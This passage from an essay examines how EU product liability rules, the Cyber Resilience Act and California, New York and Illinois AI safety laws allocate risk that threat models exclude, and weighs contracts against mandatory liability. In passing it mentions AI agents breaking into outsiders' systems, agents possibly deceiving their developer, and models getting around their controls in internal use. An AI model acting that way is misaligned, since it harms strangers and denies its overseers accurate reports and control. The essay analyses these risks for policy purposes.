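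Printing "the AI component is outside our security scope" on the box wouldn't protect the shop. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The shop would owe just as much if a hacker had exploited the flaw, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. If volunteers had written the model and given it away outside any business, they would be exempt, and the shop would have to pay all the compensation itself. Excluding a component from a threat model can therefore leave a manufacturer with more of the risk than including it would, because the manufacturer stays liable for flaws it no longer looks for.

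Some exclusions still have legal effect. A clear instruction not to use a charger outdoors affects what safety people can reasonably expect from it. A component's maker has a defense if the finished product's design caused the defect. A manufacturer can also agree not to recover its losses from a small software supplier.

The directive's larger limits are on the kinds of harm it covers, which are death, injury, recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover business losses, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers. It also doesn't cover the leak of an address by itself, though data protection law may apply. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses therefore have to rely on their contracts and on each country's ordinary law.

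### The duty to check other people's components

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies before any harm occurs. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and its main duties start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including free software that nobody sells, so that the components don't compromise the product's security. They will also have to keep an inventory of at least the components they use directly, and report any flaw they find in a component to its maintainer.

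One part has applied since September 11, 2026. It requires manufacturers to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

Due diligence does not require a firm to guarantee that its components are safe. After something like the LiteLLM attack, a firm that had locked its package versions and checked for known flaws would have a good case that it had been diligent, while a firm that had installed whatever was newest would have a poor one. For a base model, due diligence will probably mean checking where the model came from and limiting what it can access. The Act also leaves out most services that run entirely online. It covers the shop's charger and any online service the charger needs to work, but probably not the chatbot on the shop's website.

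### Three American states

No US federal law sets comparable duties for AI developers, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the largest ones. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
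| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report required |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state. An auditor could check things that outsiders can't, such as whether a company's stated security controls work.

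California's law also covers models that a company uses but never releases. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its controls, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. This addresses models like Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", which had no system card. New York amended its law before it took effect to follow California's more closely.

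These laws leave the choice of safeguards largely to the company, and their definitions are narrow. In California, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

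The laws still spread good practice beyond their borders. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU's Code and partly on SB 53, which suggests that a developer could use one document for both. A developer that did so would tend to follow the stricter rule on each point everywhere. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the state laws don't compensate victims for losses such as damaged servers.

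### Where each instrument sends the risk

A risk that a threat model excludes can pass to a party that agreed to take it, fall on a party that doesn't know about it, be covered by neither of two adjoining scopes, or return to whoever excluded it. Contracts, insurance and law each change a different part of this allocation.

| Instrument | Effect on where the risk goes |
|---|---|
| Liability cap | Sends it to the customer, who agreed but may not have noticed |
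| Copyright indemnity | Sends it to the developer, which agreed |
| Insurer's AI exclusion | Returns it to the policyholder, or drops it into a gap between two policies |
| EU research exemption | Leaves it with outsiders who don't know about it, if the broad reading is right |
| Code of Practice | Returns part of it to the developer, which can't leave out insiders |
| Product Liability Directive | Returns it to the manufacturer, for harm to consumers |
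| Cyber Resilience Act | Takes it out of the gap between maker and supplier and gives it to the maker |
| State laws | Leave it where it is, but tell more people about it |

### Contract or compulsion

There is a reasonable case for leaving all this to contract. Only the customer can know whether it will use a model to suggest film titles or to run a pharmacy. If the law made developers pay for all the harm their models cause, they would charge the film site more to cover the pharmacy's mistakes. Contracts can also change quickly. Developers started offering copyright indemnities in 2023 because business customers were worried, although no law required it. A legislature would probably have taken years and might have addressed the wrong risk.

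The market produced those indemnities because business customers knew about the copyright risk, cared about it and could take their money elsewhere. It needs those conditions to work. The shop has little bargaining power, but it can choose a cheaper model and accept the risk. Its customers can't negotiate with the developer, and neither could the small company whose website shared a name with a test's fictional target. Contracts between other people won't price in their losses unless the law makes somebody pay for them.

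The case for a mandatory scope is strongest for harm to outsiders. The law can require a company to consider threats from insiders or from its suppliers' code, whether or not its customers ask. But the company may treat a mandatory list as all it has to do, and legislators can choose exclusions just as badly as companies can. The AI Act's research exemption, for example, was based on the assumption that testing couldn't harm outsiders. Laws also take far longer to change than policies. A short list with a duty to review it, as in the Code's reference to attackers the developer should expect, stays useful longer than a fixed one.

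Contracts work well enough when two businesses both understand the risk, such as a chatbot going down for an afternoon, but they are a poor way to decide who pays when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer. Liability that no contract can exclude would give developers a reason to check for themselves that their agents are contained. The EU has so far created such liability only for harm to consumers.
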